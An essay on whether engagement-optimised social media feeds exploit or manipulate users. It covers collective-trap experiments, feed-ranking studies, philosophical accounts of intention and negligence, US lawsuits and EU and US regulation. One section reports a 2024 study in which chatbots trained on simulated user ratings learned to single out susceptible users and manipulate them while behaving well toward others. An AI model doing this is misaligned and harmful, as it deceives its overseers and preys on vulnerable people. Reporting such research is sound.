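Students first considered deactivating their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers offered each student money to do this, raising or lowering the offer after each answer until they knew to within $20 the least the student would accept. They explained that a computer would later draw an offer at random, and that a student chosen for the study would get that amount only if it was at least what they had asked for. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more could lose them a good offer but could not increase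 the payment.

The students then faced the same choice, this time assuming that the researchers had asked all other participating students at their university to quit too. Finally, they decided whether all participating students, including themselves, should quit together. Students who wanted this could give up money to get it, and those who didn't could say how much they would need to be paid.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
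|---|---|---|
| Average payment users want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users want if the researchers have asked the others to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for the users to quit | $65 | $39 |

On average, the TikTok users who wanted $55 to leave the app by themselves would have paid $24 for everybody to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that many of them are in a collective trap, using an app they would rather did not exist. Similarly, when the front rows stand at a concert, everyone behind them has to stand to see, though most would rather the whole audience stayed seated.

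A little notation makes the inference exact. Let u(1, X) be the value to a student of using TikTok when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it. Count a campus without TikTok as zero. The experiment then gives, for the average user:

payment to quit alone = u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

value of TikTok's existence = u(1, X) = −$24

It follows that u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −$79. Compared with being on a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off now and would be $79 worse off if they alone quit.

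People who argue that TikTok must benefit its users because they choose to use it are relying on the $55. Their choice shows that u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X). To conclude that they benefit, one must also assume that u(0, X) is zero, meaning that going without a product does a person no harm however many others have it. That assumption is reasonable for toothpaste but not for the app on which a student's friends make plans. The argument doesn't depend on weak self-control, because perfectly rational students could end up in the same trap.

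The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. On Instagram, 76 per cent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 per cent mentioned addiction. On TikTok the figures were 40 and 33 per cent, so friends may play a larger part in keeping these users on Instagram than on TikTok, and the videos a smaller one.

A complication comes from the payments students wanted when the researchers had asked the others to quit too. Combining all the TikTok figures gives the approximate value of each situation to the average user, if one treats the others as having quit completely:

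| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have quit |
|---|---|---|
| **The student uses TikTok** | −$24 | $39 |
| **The student doesn't use TikTok** | −$79 | $0 |

Each student does better by using TikTok, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two platforms competing for users' hours. If a whole campus agreed to quit, each student would be tempted to go back, perhaps because, as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, people enjoy being among the few who know about new trends. So a pact to quit wouldn't be enough unless something held students to it.

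Competition for status might explain why TikTok is worth less to its users when everyone has it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a separate paper on "rat races", in which users compete for likes and followers by promoting themselves more and more, without benefiting as a group.

### Doubts about the trap

To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or liked the idea of banning things, Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to 272 students who used map apps. These students placed a positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 per cent would have preferred a world without them. By comparison, among users and non-users together, 57 per cent preferred a world without TikTok and 58 per cent a world without Instagram.

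The evidence that Instagram is a trap is weaker than the averages suggest. More than half of its users would not have paid for everyone to quit, and the median user valued its existence at $10. A minority who strongly wanted it gone pulled the average below zero. Yet 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, while only 33 per cent of TikTok users said the same of TikTok. The payments concern four weeks at one university and the survey question concerns the whole world, so the results needn't match. Still, it is awkward that the two measures differ on which platform is the worse trap.

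Many users also declined to take part. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to give the researchers their account names. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The study therefore probably overestimates how common the trap is.

The mass deactivation never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage this anywhere. They concede that their instructions may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of the deactivation happening at about 45 per cent, so they had some reason to take the choice seriously. An attempt to run the experiment in person at the University of Chicago produced only 12 usable responses.

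Another result doesn't fit the collective trap very well. The researchers asked users to rank three outcomes: quitting alone, everyone quitting and nobody quitting. About three in ten users of each platform ranked quitting alone first. They could have done that at any time, yet only 8 per cent of TikTok users and 14 per cent of Instagram users were willing to do it without payment. This looks more like weak self-control than a collective trap, though some students may have both problems.

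In *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief about the experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that college students are not typical users and call for research on the wider population. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several popular platforms had never been invented. Other people evidently share the students' wish, though the survey doesn't show how much they would pay for it to come true.

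Facebook's opening to American colleges, in stages over 2004 and 2005, comes closer to a test on whole campuses. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered launch to estimate the site's effect on students and found that it worsened their mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. As Allcott and colleagues point out, that is roughly 40 per cent larger than the effect of leaving Facebook in the election experiment. One would expect a larger effect if part of the harm comes from everybody joining at once. The comparison is loose, because Facebook has changed so much since then. It had no news feed at the time, so engagement-optimised ranking cannot have caused the harm.

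### Changing the feed instead of leaving it

Someone who quits Instagram loses their friends' photographs along with the software that ranks them, so experiments on quitting can't isolate the effect of the ranking. To measure that, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change the order of the posts. The two kinds of experiment could easily give different answers. A person might gain a great deal from Facebook and still get a worse version than the company could provide, which is all a complaint about unfair terms requires. Or Instagram might make someone miserable because their friends are richer, in which case a chronological feed would too.

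*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Almost 5,000 completed the study. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off had a significant effect on wellbeing.

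Users who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events, but switching it off did not move people back. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. An experiment that only turns ranking off, such as Meta's test of chronological feeds in 2020, may therefore miss effects that years of ranking have already had. Such lasting effects can't fully explain why turning ranking off made no significant difference to wellbeing, though, since turning it on made no significant difference either.

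*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* was a six-month study on Facebook, X and Reddit. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or altered them in one of five ways, for example by raising posts that showed compassion or curiosity. Average time spent on each platform changed by less than half a minute a day. The researchers asked participants how often they had felt cheerful, calm and rested, and found no effect on wellbeing. Participants did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the new ranking inserted news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, so a feed that makes people less hostile to their political opponents may be slightly less pleasant to read.

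These results are evidence against the claim that ranking by engagement makes people noticeably unhappy, but they don't refute it. Leaving Facebook improved mood by only 0.06 standard deviations, and reordering its posts would presumably do less. In the X experiment, the margin of error for engagement was about 0.07 standard deviations among people who turned the ranking off and 0.11 among those who turned it on. If the estimates for wellbeing were similarly imprecise, the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the effect of leaving Facebook.

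The browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, but people scroll mostly on phones. None of its five rankings was designed to make it easier to stop scrolling, the change that most interests critics worried about self-control. Both experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone who posts kept writing for the ordinary ranking. If a platform changed the feed for all its users, people would probably post different things, and experiments on scattered individuals can't measure that effect.

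### What follows for individual and structural accounts

The deactivation experiments limit how much harm a critic can claim on an interactional account of exploitation. Most people do not become much happier by leaving Facebook or Instagram, so Bhargava and Velasquez's argument probably applies to a minority, which may include some young women on Instagram. But a critic can still say that a platform uses people's weaknesses, or gives them worse terms than it could, because neither complaint requires users to be worse off than they would be without it.

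The trap strengthens the interactional case on a question Susser raises, whether people accept a platform's terms because they lack decent alternatives. A student who dislikes TikTok can delete it, but will still be on a campus where other students use it. TikTok's popularity has made life without it worse, whereas the traveller's arrival in the desert did not change how badly off the hiker would be without the water.

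It is less clear that the company wrongs anyone by this, since other students make the plans without the absent one. The company is most clearly responsible where its design makes being absent worse for users. Bursztyn and colleagues mention companies that tie messaging apps to social media. They also mention Apple's green bubbles, which mark messages from people without iPhones and which some teenagers dread. Some Instagram posts disappear after a limited time, so anyone who stays away for a week can't catch up. On an interactional account, such features can be condemned because a company chose them and they put pressure on particular people.

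A structural account fits better where the pressure comes simply from the number of people using an app. The experiment supports Benn and Lazar's claim that people may accept individually what they would reject as a group, although it concerns whether a platform exists, not how its profits are divided. Competition does little to relieve the pressure, because nearly all the students who used Instagram or TikTok used both. They could move their time from Instagram to TikTok whenever they liked, but they would still fear missing out.

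A trap alone does not amount to exploitation. Bursztyn and colleagues also report survey evidence that a large share of consumers would prefer a world without luxury goods, yet few people would say that a handbag maker exploits everyone who feels worse for not owning its bags. A structural critic has to explain why platforms are different, and what platforms owe to the 40 per cent of TikTok users who would not pay to have TikTok removed. A critic of engagement-optimised ranking in particular needs further evidence, because a trap could also form around a chronological feed and the students' experiment did not vary the ranking.

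## Whether a company can exploit users without intending to

A collective trap can arise without anyone planning it, and a platform can keep tired people awake without anyone there having decided to. Yet several definitions that critics rely on require intention. Benn and Lazar define exploitation as intentionally taking advantage of an imbalance, and Susser and colleagues count only intentional influence as manipulation. If a ranking model learned that Maya watches longest at 1 a.m., and no employee knew, the company seems not to have exploited or manipulated her under these definitions.

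Allen Wood's definition doesn't mention intention, but it involves using a person's weakness, and it is hard to use something without knowing about it. A landlord whose absent-minded tenant pays the rent twice one month gains from the tenant's weakness, but he is hardly taking advantage of it until he notices. A critic can respond by arguing that the wrong needs no intention, or by looking for intention in what the company did after it found out that it was gaining from its users' weaknesses.

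### How a model finds a weakness that nobody looked for

A ranking model can respond to a user's depression, youth or gambling problem without any data that mentions them, just as it could learn when Maya is tired. A weakness that affects behaviour leaves traces in the model's training data, and a model that uses those traces to predict better is in effect using the weakness.

Suppose a video platform has a million users, 2 per cent of whom have a gambling problem. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The platform doesn't know who they are. But 60 per cent of them, and only 1 per cent of everyone else, often open the app after midnight and linger over football odds. Problem gamblers finish 80 per cent of the betting videos they see, while other users finish 10 per cent. Both groups finish 30 per cent of the cookery videos they see.

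| | Users with the midnight habit | Users without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Other people | 9,800 | 970,200 |
| Predicted chance of finishing a betting video | 49% | 11% |
| Predicted chance of finishing a cookery video | 30% | 30% |
| Video ranked first | Betting | Cookery |

The model has data only on the habit, but it still puts betting videos first for a group in which 55 per cent of people have a gambling problem, and cookery first for everyone else. If the platform had shown everybody the cookery video, users would have finished about 300,000 videos. With the personalised ranking they finish about 304,000. An engineer looking at the results would see a rise of just over 1 per cent but not where it came from.

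Deleting sensitive information would not help, since the platform in the example never had any. A company could instead check whether its system treats vulnerable people differently, or whether the numbers inside the model separate them from other users. Both checks require the company to find out who is vulnerable, which is the kind of information people least want a platform to have. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting volunteers who disclose a gambling problem and agree to share their feeds. Graff points out that human moderators can remove false posts, but to stop a system from playing on individual weaknesses they would have to know each user's weaknesses, which would be impractical and an invasion of privacy.

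### An experiment with chatbots

The gambling example shows only that this could happen. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, reports something like it in a different kind of system. The researchers trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, to earn good ratings from users simulated by other software, in conversations such as one in which a troubled person asks for support. Some of these simulated users gave high ratings to manipulative or harmful replies.

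The models reliably learned to give such replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards the rest. A tester who tried the chatbot as an ordinary user would probably have found nothing wrong. Extra safety training and filtering out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

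Nobody had told the models to look for susceptible people, but training rewarded them for finding such people because it credited any reply that earned a good rating. Likewise, a feed scores higher by treating people differently wherever they respond differently, and its average results can easily hide what happens to 2 per cent of users.

Other parts of the experiment don't carry over to feeds. A chatbot can compose a reply for one person, whereas a feed has to choose among existing posts, though there may be billions of them. The researchers also deliberately made some users susceptible, so their results can't show how many real people are. A feed may be worse in one respect, because the chatbots succeeded only if users approved, while time spent on a feed counts towards its success even when someone disapproves of what they are watching but is too tired to stop.

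### Where the intention could be

Graff argues that theories of manipulation apply poorly to feeds because most of them require a manipulative state of mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle says manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from standards that the manipulators themselves accept. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much or towards the wrong ends. She too thinks it requires intent, though perhaps not conscious intent.

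Graff gives a good reason for this requirement. Alice's feed has made her feel insecure by showing her photographs of friends at parties. Suppose that, instead of seeing an advert for concert tickets, she gets a message from her friend Brandon inviting her to the concert. She may say yes out of insecurity, just as she might have bought a ticket because of the advert. But Brandon has not manipulated her, since he had no idea how she felt.

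With a feed, it is unclear who could have the intention. The company is one candidate, but most philosophers who accept that groups have intentions explain them in terms of the intentions of individuals. An outsider could infer a company's intentions from its decisions and statements, but companies control their statements carefully, and these are usually too general to show what the company intends. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen find evidence of a manipulative intention in Google's advice to app developers to "consider multiple monetization models" to maximise revenue. Graff replies that wanting revenue does not show what kind of influence a company means to use to get it.

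Individual employees are no easier to accuse. In the gambling example, one engineer might have decided to record how long people pause, another might have set the weight for finishing a video, and a manager might have approved the new ranking because it raised the total by 1 per cent. Each could truthfully deny having meant to target gamblers. Graff cites Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who observe that a group can sometimes foresee a harm that none of its members could reasonably have foreseen alone. Graff also advises critics not to rely on the claim that the algorithm itself has intentions, because whether software can have them is so controversial.

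In their chapter of the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt accept that systems that maximise engagement may manipulate users without anyone intending it. They describe this manipulation as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to one person's plan. That probably describes many feeds accurately, but it leaves open who is to blame when a user is harmed.

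Platforms openly intend to increase engagement, so Graff's argument can show at most that they lack the more specific intention to increase it by playing on users' weaknesses. It isn't obvious that this should matter so much. Suppose a shop owner pays a salesman on commission, tells him to sell as much as he can, and asks not to hear how. The salesman discovers that lonely pensioners will buy almost anything from someone who stays to chat. Most people would blame the owner as well as the salesman. If a ranking model found the same pensioners instead, the owner would have behaved exactly as before and made the same money, so it would be strange if the pensioners no longer had any complaint of exploitation.

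A defender could answer that the salesman did the exploiting and the owner was only reckless, so without a salesman there is only recklessness. This position is consistent, but it has the awkward result that a company can reduce exploitation by automating its sales force, even if it treats no customer better.

### Risk instead of intention

One way to define manipulation without referring to intention is to ask why an influence takes the form it does. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson propose that something manipulates a person only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps to explain why it occurs. Under this proposal, Brandon did not manipulate Alice, because he would have sent his message whatever mood she was in. The advert does meet the condition, since it appeared when it did partly because people in Alice's mood tend to click.

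Graff thinks this is an improvement, but objects that usually nobody can explain why a complex neural network produced a particular result. If the charge depended on such an explanation, a company could escape it by using a system that it doesn't understand. He therefore proposes that an influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain. Autonomy here means being able to act for good reasons and keep to one's own longer-term commitments. He leaves open whether this wrong should be called manipulation.

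This makes the wrong a kind of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Graff would hold a platform responsible if it "either knew or should have known" of the risk and did nothing. He also doesn't require proof that a feed undermined a particular person's decision. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can tell which of them will develop cancer, or whether asbestos caused it.

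Nys and Engelen object to views of this kind. They argue that people often act irrationally anyway because of chance factors such as the weather or a bad night's sleep, so a feed may not take away any autonomy they would otherwise have had. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a feed need only leave people with substantially less of it. He thinks feeds probably do this because they act on passing moods without the restraint a friend would show.

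The comparison with asbestos assumes that the general risk is well established. Doctors know that asbestos causes cancer because researchers have compared people who were exposed to it with people who were not. Graff says his own examples are mostly illustrations and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to others. The experiments on time limits provide some of that evidence, but they did not isolate the effect of ranking.

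Graff's account also omits a condition of exploitation, which is that someone gains from the weakness. The housing company would have been just as negligent if it had lost money on the building. Platforms do gain, so a critic can add this to Graff's account, but the complaint then becomes that the company profited from a risk it should have known about. That sounds worse than negligence, though perhaps not quite as bad as what the traveller did to the hiker.

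### Whether carelessness is enough

Klenk would keep the word "manipulation" but define it as a kind of carelessness. On his view, manipulators aim to get someone to do, believe or feel something, and do not care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. They need not want to mislead anyone or know of any weakness. Klenk published this view before Graff's paper, but it works as a reply because it does not require the intention that Graff has trouble finding.

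An engagement-optimised feed fits this description well. The company aims to keep people watching, and a formula that counts only seconds of viewing does not measure why they watch. Carelessness is also easier to establish in an organisation than intention, because proving intention requires finding out what people were thinking. To show carelessness, it may be enough that the company never checked whether more viewing time meant happier users.

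But the dumpling video seems to count as manipulation too. The feed showed it to Maya because she was likely to watch it, and would have shown it whether or not she had any reason to watch it. Klenk could say that the method was careless even though it turned out well, like driving with closed eyes on an empty road. That is a plausible criticism of the company, but most people would find it odd to tell Maya that her feed manipulated her into learning to cook.

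Carelessness also comes in degrees. A platform that surveys its users, or lowers the score of posts they are likely to mark "not interested", takes some care over what they want. Klenk's view therefore counts most heavily against feeds that rank by engagement alone. Like Graff's, it does not by itself establish exploitation, because someone can be careless about other people's reasons without gaining anything.

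### Knowing about an effect and keeping it

A company doesn't usually stay ignorant of how its product affects users. It runs tests, employs researchers and receives complaints, and eventually someone may report that a feature keeps people on the platform when they want to leave. The company is then in a similar position to a landlord who notices that his tenant has paid the rent twice by mistake. If the landlord keeps quiet and spends the money, he is taking advantage of the tenant, even though he did nothing to cause the mistake.

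Knowledge alone can't be enough, however. Every supermarket knows that some of its customers drink too much, and it doesn't exploit all of them by continuing to sell wine. The difference may be whether the company's decision depends on the weakness. Suppose a new feature costs $5 million a year to run and brings in $10 million, and the company learns that part of this revenue comes from people who are trying to stop.

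| | Revenue from people trying to stop | Revenue from everyone else | Profit without the people trying to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | $2m | $8m | $3m |
| Feature B | $8m | $2m | −$3m |

The company would keep feature A even if everyone who wanted to stop managed to do so. Their difficulty stopping is a side effect, though the company might still owe them a way to turn the feature off. Feature B, however, makes money only because those people can't stop. A company that knows this and keeps feature B for the profit is relying on their weakness, even if every manager regrets it.

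This resembles the proposal by Pepp and colleagues, except that it requires an explanation of the company's decision, not of the model's output. Graff's objection is much weaker against this version, because managers who decide to keep a feature usually have reasons, and may have written them down, even if nobody can explain why a neural network ranked one clip above another.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it can excuse a company too easily. If a feature makes a few people seriously miserable, it hardly matters to them that the company could have done without their money. Critics can still accuse the company of harm or negligence, but the charge of exploitation is weaker. Second, if a company exploits users only when it knows about the harm, it can protect itself by closing its research department. Courts and philosophers often treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge for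 this reason, and it seems right to do the same when a company had good grounds for suspicion and chose not to look. A company that honestly failed to think of the question has been negligent, but "exploited" seems too strong.

### What the American trials showed about knowledge

Lawsuits in the United States have produced much of the public evidence about what companies knew. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What’s the latest in the trials* (2026), plaintiffs in thousands of cases accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of deliberately designing their platforms to keep young people hooked. The companies deny that their products have contributed to depression, anxiety or a wider crisis in young people's mental health, and say they take steps to protect their youngest users. They also argue that a federal law, Section 230, shields them from claims over what their users post. Techdirt objects that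 the plaintiffs' lawyers have evaded that law by relabelling editorial decisions as product defects.

The best-known internal documents came out before any of the trials. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published articles on internal research at Facebook (now Meta), whose researchers had written on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries, and that on most other problems more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. A group of state attorneys general began the investigation behind the largest lawsuit after the articles appeared (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

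The slide is good evidence that people inside the company had reason to worry about some teenage girls, but much weaker evidence that Meta knew it was profiting from a weakness. A girl who feels worse about her body after seeing Instagram might use it more, less, or the same amount. To support a charge of exploitation, a document would have to connect the problem with the time people spent on Instagram or the money they brought in. The leaked 2017 document about teenagers' moods comes closer, because a company that can tell when young people need "a confidence boost" could profit from that knowledge, but it doesn't show that Facebook did.

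Juries in two states ruled against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. In New Mexico, the state accused the company of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on its services and of misleading the public about how safe those services were. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the state also argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew. The jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Meta said it would appeal.

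What the company knew was therefore central to the New Mexico case, but much of the case concerned adults who prey on children. Hiding what it knows about such people is a very serious thing for a company to do, but it doesn't show that the company holds users against their will. Critics of engagement-optimised feeds shouldn't cite the $375 million as evidence that it does.

The Los Angeles case was more directly about the design of feeds. A young woman said she had become addicted to social media and developed depression and anxiety as a result. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent, and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and YouTube appealed in July,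 according to News Radio 96.7's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The appeal was still pending in October.

A third trial, which might have settled more about what Meta knew, opened in a federal court in Oakland in August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the plaintiffs. They were among 29 states that had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta intentionally designed addictive systems despite knowing the risks (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety. He said that it concentrated on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them, because it makes no money from people who "step away from the product". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, then began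 his testimony by defending Meta's record on child safety and privacy. The company has introduced separate accounts for teenagers with stronger protections, which Béjar's side of the argument regards as cosmetic.

Béjar's account comes close to describing feature B, in which a company knows its product is bad for some people and keeps it because of the revenue. But he was one witness, and the jury never decided whether to believe him. On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and change its platforms to settle with nearly every state, and the judge approved the deal the same day.

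The settlement was about equal to a month of Meta's revenue in 2025, but its size is not necessarily an admission of wrongdoing. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Although legal experts thought this very unlikely, even a small chance of a far larger loss gives a company a reason to settle a case it expects to win.

Settlements have since kept other cases from juries too. A second trial over individual claims began in Los Angeles on 28 October. The plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled two days later, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

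### What a negligence verdict establishes

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused them harm. In a civil case, the jury need only think this more likely than not. The Los Angeles jury therefore concluded that a reasonably careful company would probably have acted differently, and that the young woman would probably have suffered less as a result. This is significant because defenders of the platforms deny both points.

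Negligence is close to what Graff describes, since a company can be negligent about a risk it should have known about but didn't. According to AP's (2026) stronger description, the jury concluded that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. On that description, the verdict also resembles Klenk's idea of carelessness, in which a company pursues an aim without caring how this affects people.

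Neither description amounts to exploitation, because negligence and exploitation have different requirements. Negligence requires harm, but the negligent person need not gain from it, as when a daydreaming driver runs someone over. On most accounts, exploitation requires that the exploiter gain, and it can occur without harm, as in the desert sale. A court would therefore have no reason to hear a negligence claim from the hiker, and a jury can find a platform negligent without considering whether it kept too much of the surplus or treated the user without respect.

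The verdict also concerns one person, who began using these services as a child. It doesn't establish how many others suffered in the same way, and it is even less informative about adults who scroll for longer than they meant to. The jury considered the platforms' design as a whole, so we can't tell from the verdict how much of the blame belongs to the ranking and how much to features that a chronological feed could also have.

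A finding of exploitation would need evidence that a company learned a feature was holding people against their own judgement and chose to keep it because of what those people were worth to the company. The Oakland jury might have heard such evidence, or heard it refuted. The states had expected to question Mark Zuckerberg, who was better placed than almost anyone to explain why Meta kept the features it did, but the case settled before he testified.

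## Which remedies fit each account of the wrong

If platforms wrong users by playing on their weaknesses, a company could remedy this by making its app easier to stop using, and still keep all its profits. If the wrong is that users get too little in return, the company could share its profits with them without changing the feed. Neither remedy would satisfy a critic who blames the market, because a rival that made no such change would gain from the company's restraint. Someone who thinks feeds merely persuade will see little to remedy, at least for adults.

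Most rules that governments have adopted or proposed concern users' weaknesses. They restrict what a feed may do to users but do not address how the gains are divided.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the law closest to the philosophers' idea of exploitation. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

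The ban can apply to feeds, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers from data what to recommend. It also doesn't require showing that anyone at the company meant to manipulate users, since a harmful effect is enough.

The list of vulnerabilities is a bigger obstacle. It covers a 13-year-old, and might cover a problem gambler if a gambling disorder counts as a disability, but it does not cover Maya's tiredness at 1 a.m. or ordinary weak self-control. Half an hour of lost sleep is also hardly significant harm, although the Act's preamble allows for harms that build up over time. Because the ban requires harm, it is closer to Bhargava and Velasquez's argument than to Wood's, and it would not apply to the traveller who sells water in the desert.

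### Duties on the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act focuses less on individual users. Every online platform that recommends posts must explain the main factors in its ranking. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not profile the user, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to people's mental health.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, made a preliminary finding in February 2026 that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false". Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) that a fine could reach 6 per cent of the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The company reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would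 put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The February findings covered TikTok's personalised recommendations as well as features that a chronological feed could also have, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Further findings in November concentrated on the recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the November findings as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials also said that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, which would make it hard for the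 company to claim it was unaware of them.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to users' stated preferences, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate", and it can respond before the Commission decides.

Dropping viewing time makes sense on the two-selves model, in which a long visit may reflect either interest or an inability to stop. But a system could learn nearly the same thing from which videos Maya finishes, so the company would have to drop close substitutes like this too. None of the ranking experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit removed viewing time alone, so any estimate of how much this would reduce overuse is largely a guess.

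Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the law's attention to design but thinks enforcement is too slow. The Commission opened its investigation more than two years ago, yet Amnesty International's research, which Dittmer cites, found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Platforms write their own risk assessments, and regulators then have to prove these inadequate without clear standards to judge them by. Dittmer wants binding standards and wants companies to have to prove that they comply.

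### An off switch for addictive features

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would extend consumer law to features that hold people's attention. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it came into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU law.

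The draft EU Digital Fairness Act would let users switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). This foresight test resembles Graff's standard, which holds a company responsible for risks it should have known about. The draft also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could then treat another half-hour of scrolling as something a company obtained unfairly, even though the user bought nothing. That helps critics who regard attention as a form of payment.

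The draft's concept of vulnerability is broader than the AI Act's because it includes any circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This might cover grief, but probably not an ordinary late night.

The main complaint in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is that an off switch leaves the work to the user. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred to opt in. People who answer consultations are not typical consumers, but the experiment on time limits suggests that Domínguez de Olazábal is right to worry, because few people use limits they have to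 look for. Making every new user choose whether to have the features on or off would avoid presuming either preference.

ITIF (2026), a think tank for technology policy, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. It is right about the diagnosis, but the case for an off switch doesn't depend on one. Apps also differ from books because an app can stop autoplay for one user with almost no effect on anybody else, whereas a publisher can't make a novel's chapter endings duller for one reader who wants to stop.

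The switch would do less about ranking. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks among the features it covers. Someone who turned all of these off could still get a feed ranked for engagement.

### American laws on children's feeds

American states have gone further on ranking, but only for children.

| Law | Protects | Main restrictions | Status in early December 2026 |
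|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 976 | Under-18s | No feed built on past behaviour without a parent's consent; one hour a day by default | A judge refused to block key parts in August |
| California's AB 1709 | Under-16s | No "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations | Due in January 2027; Meta, Google and TikTok have sued |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No personalised feed, or overnight notifications about it, without a parent's consent | Due on 25 January 2027; a trade group has sued |

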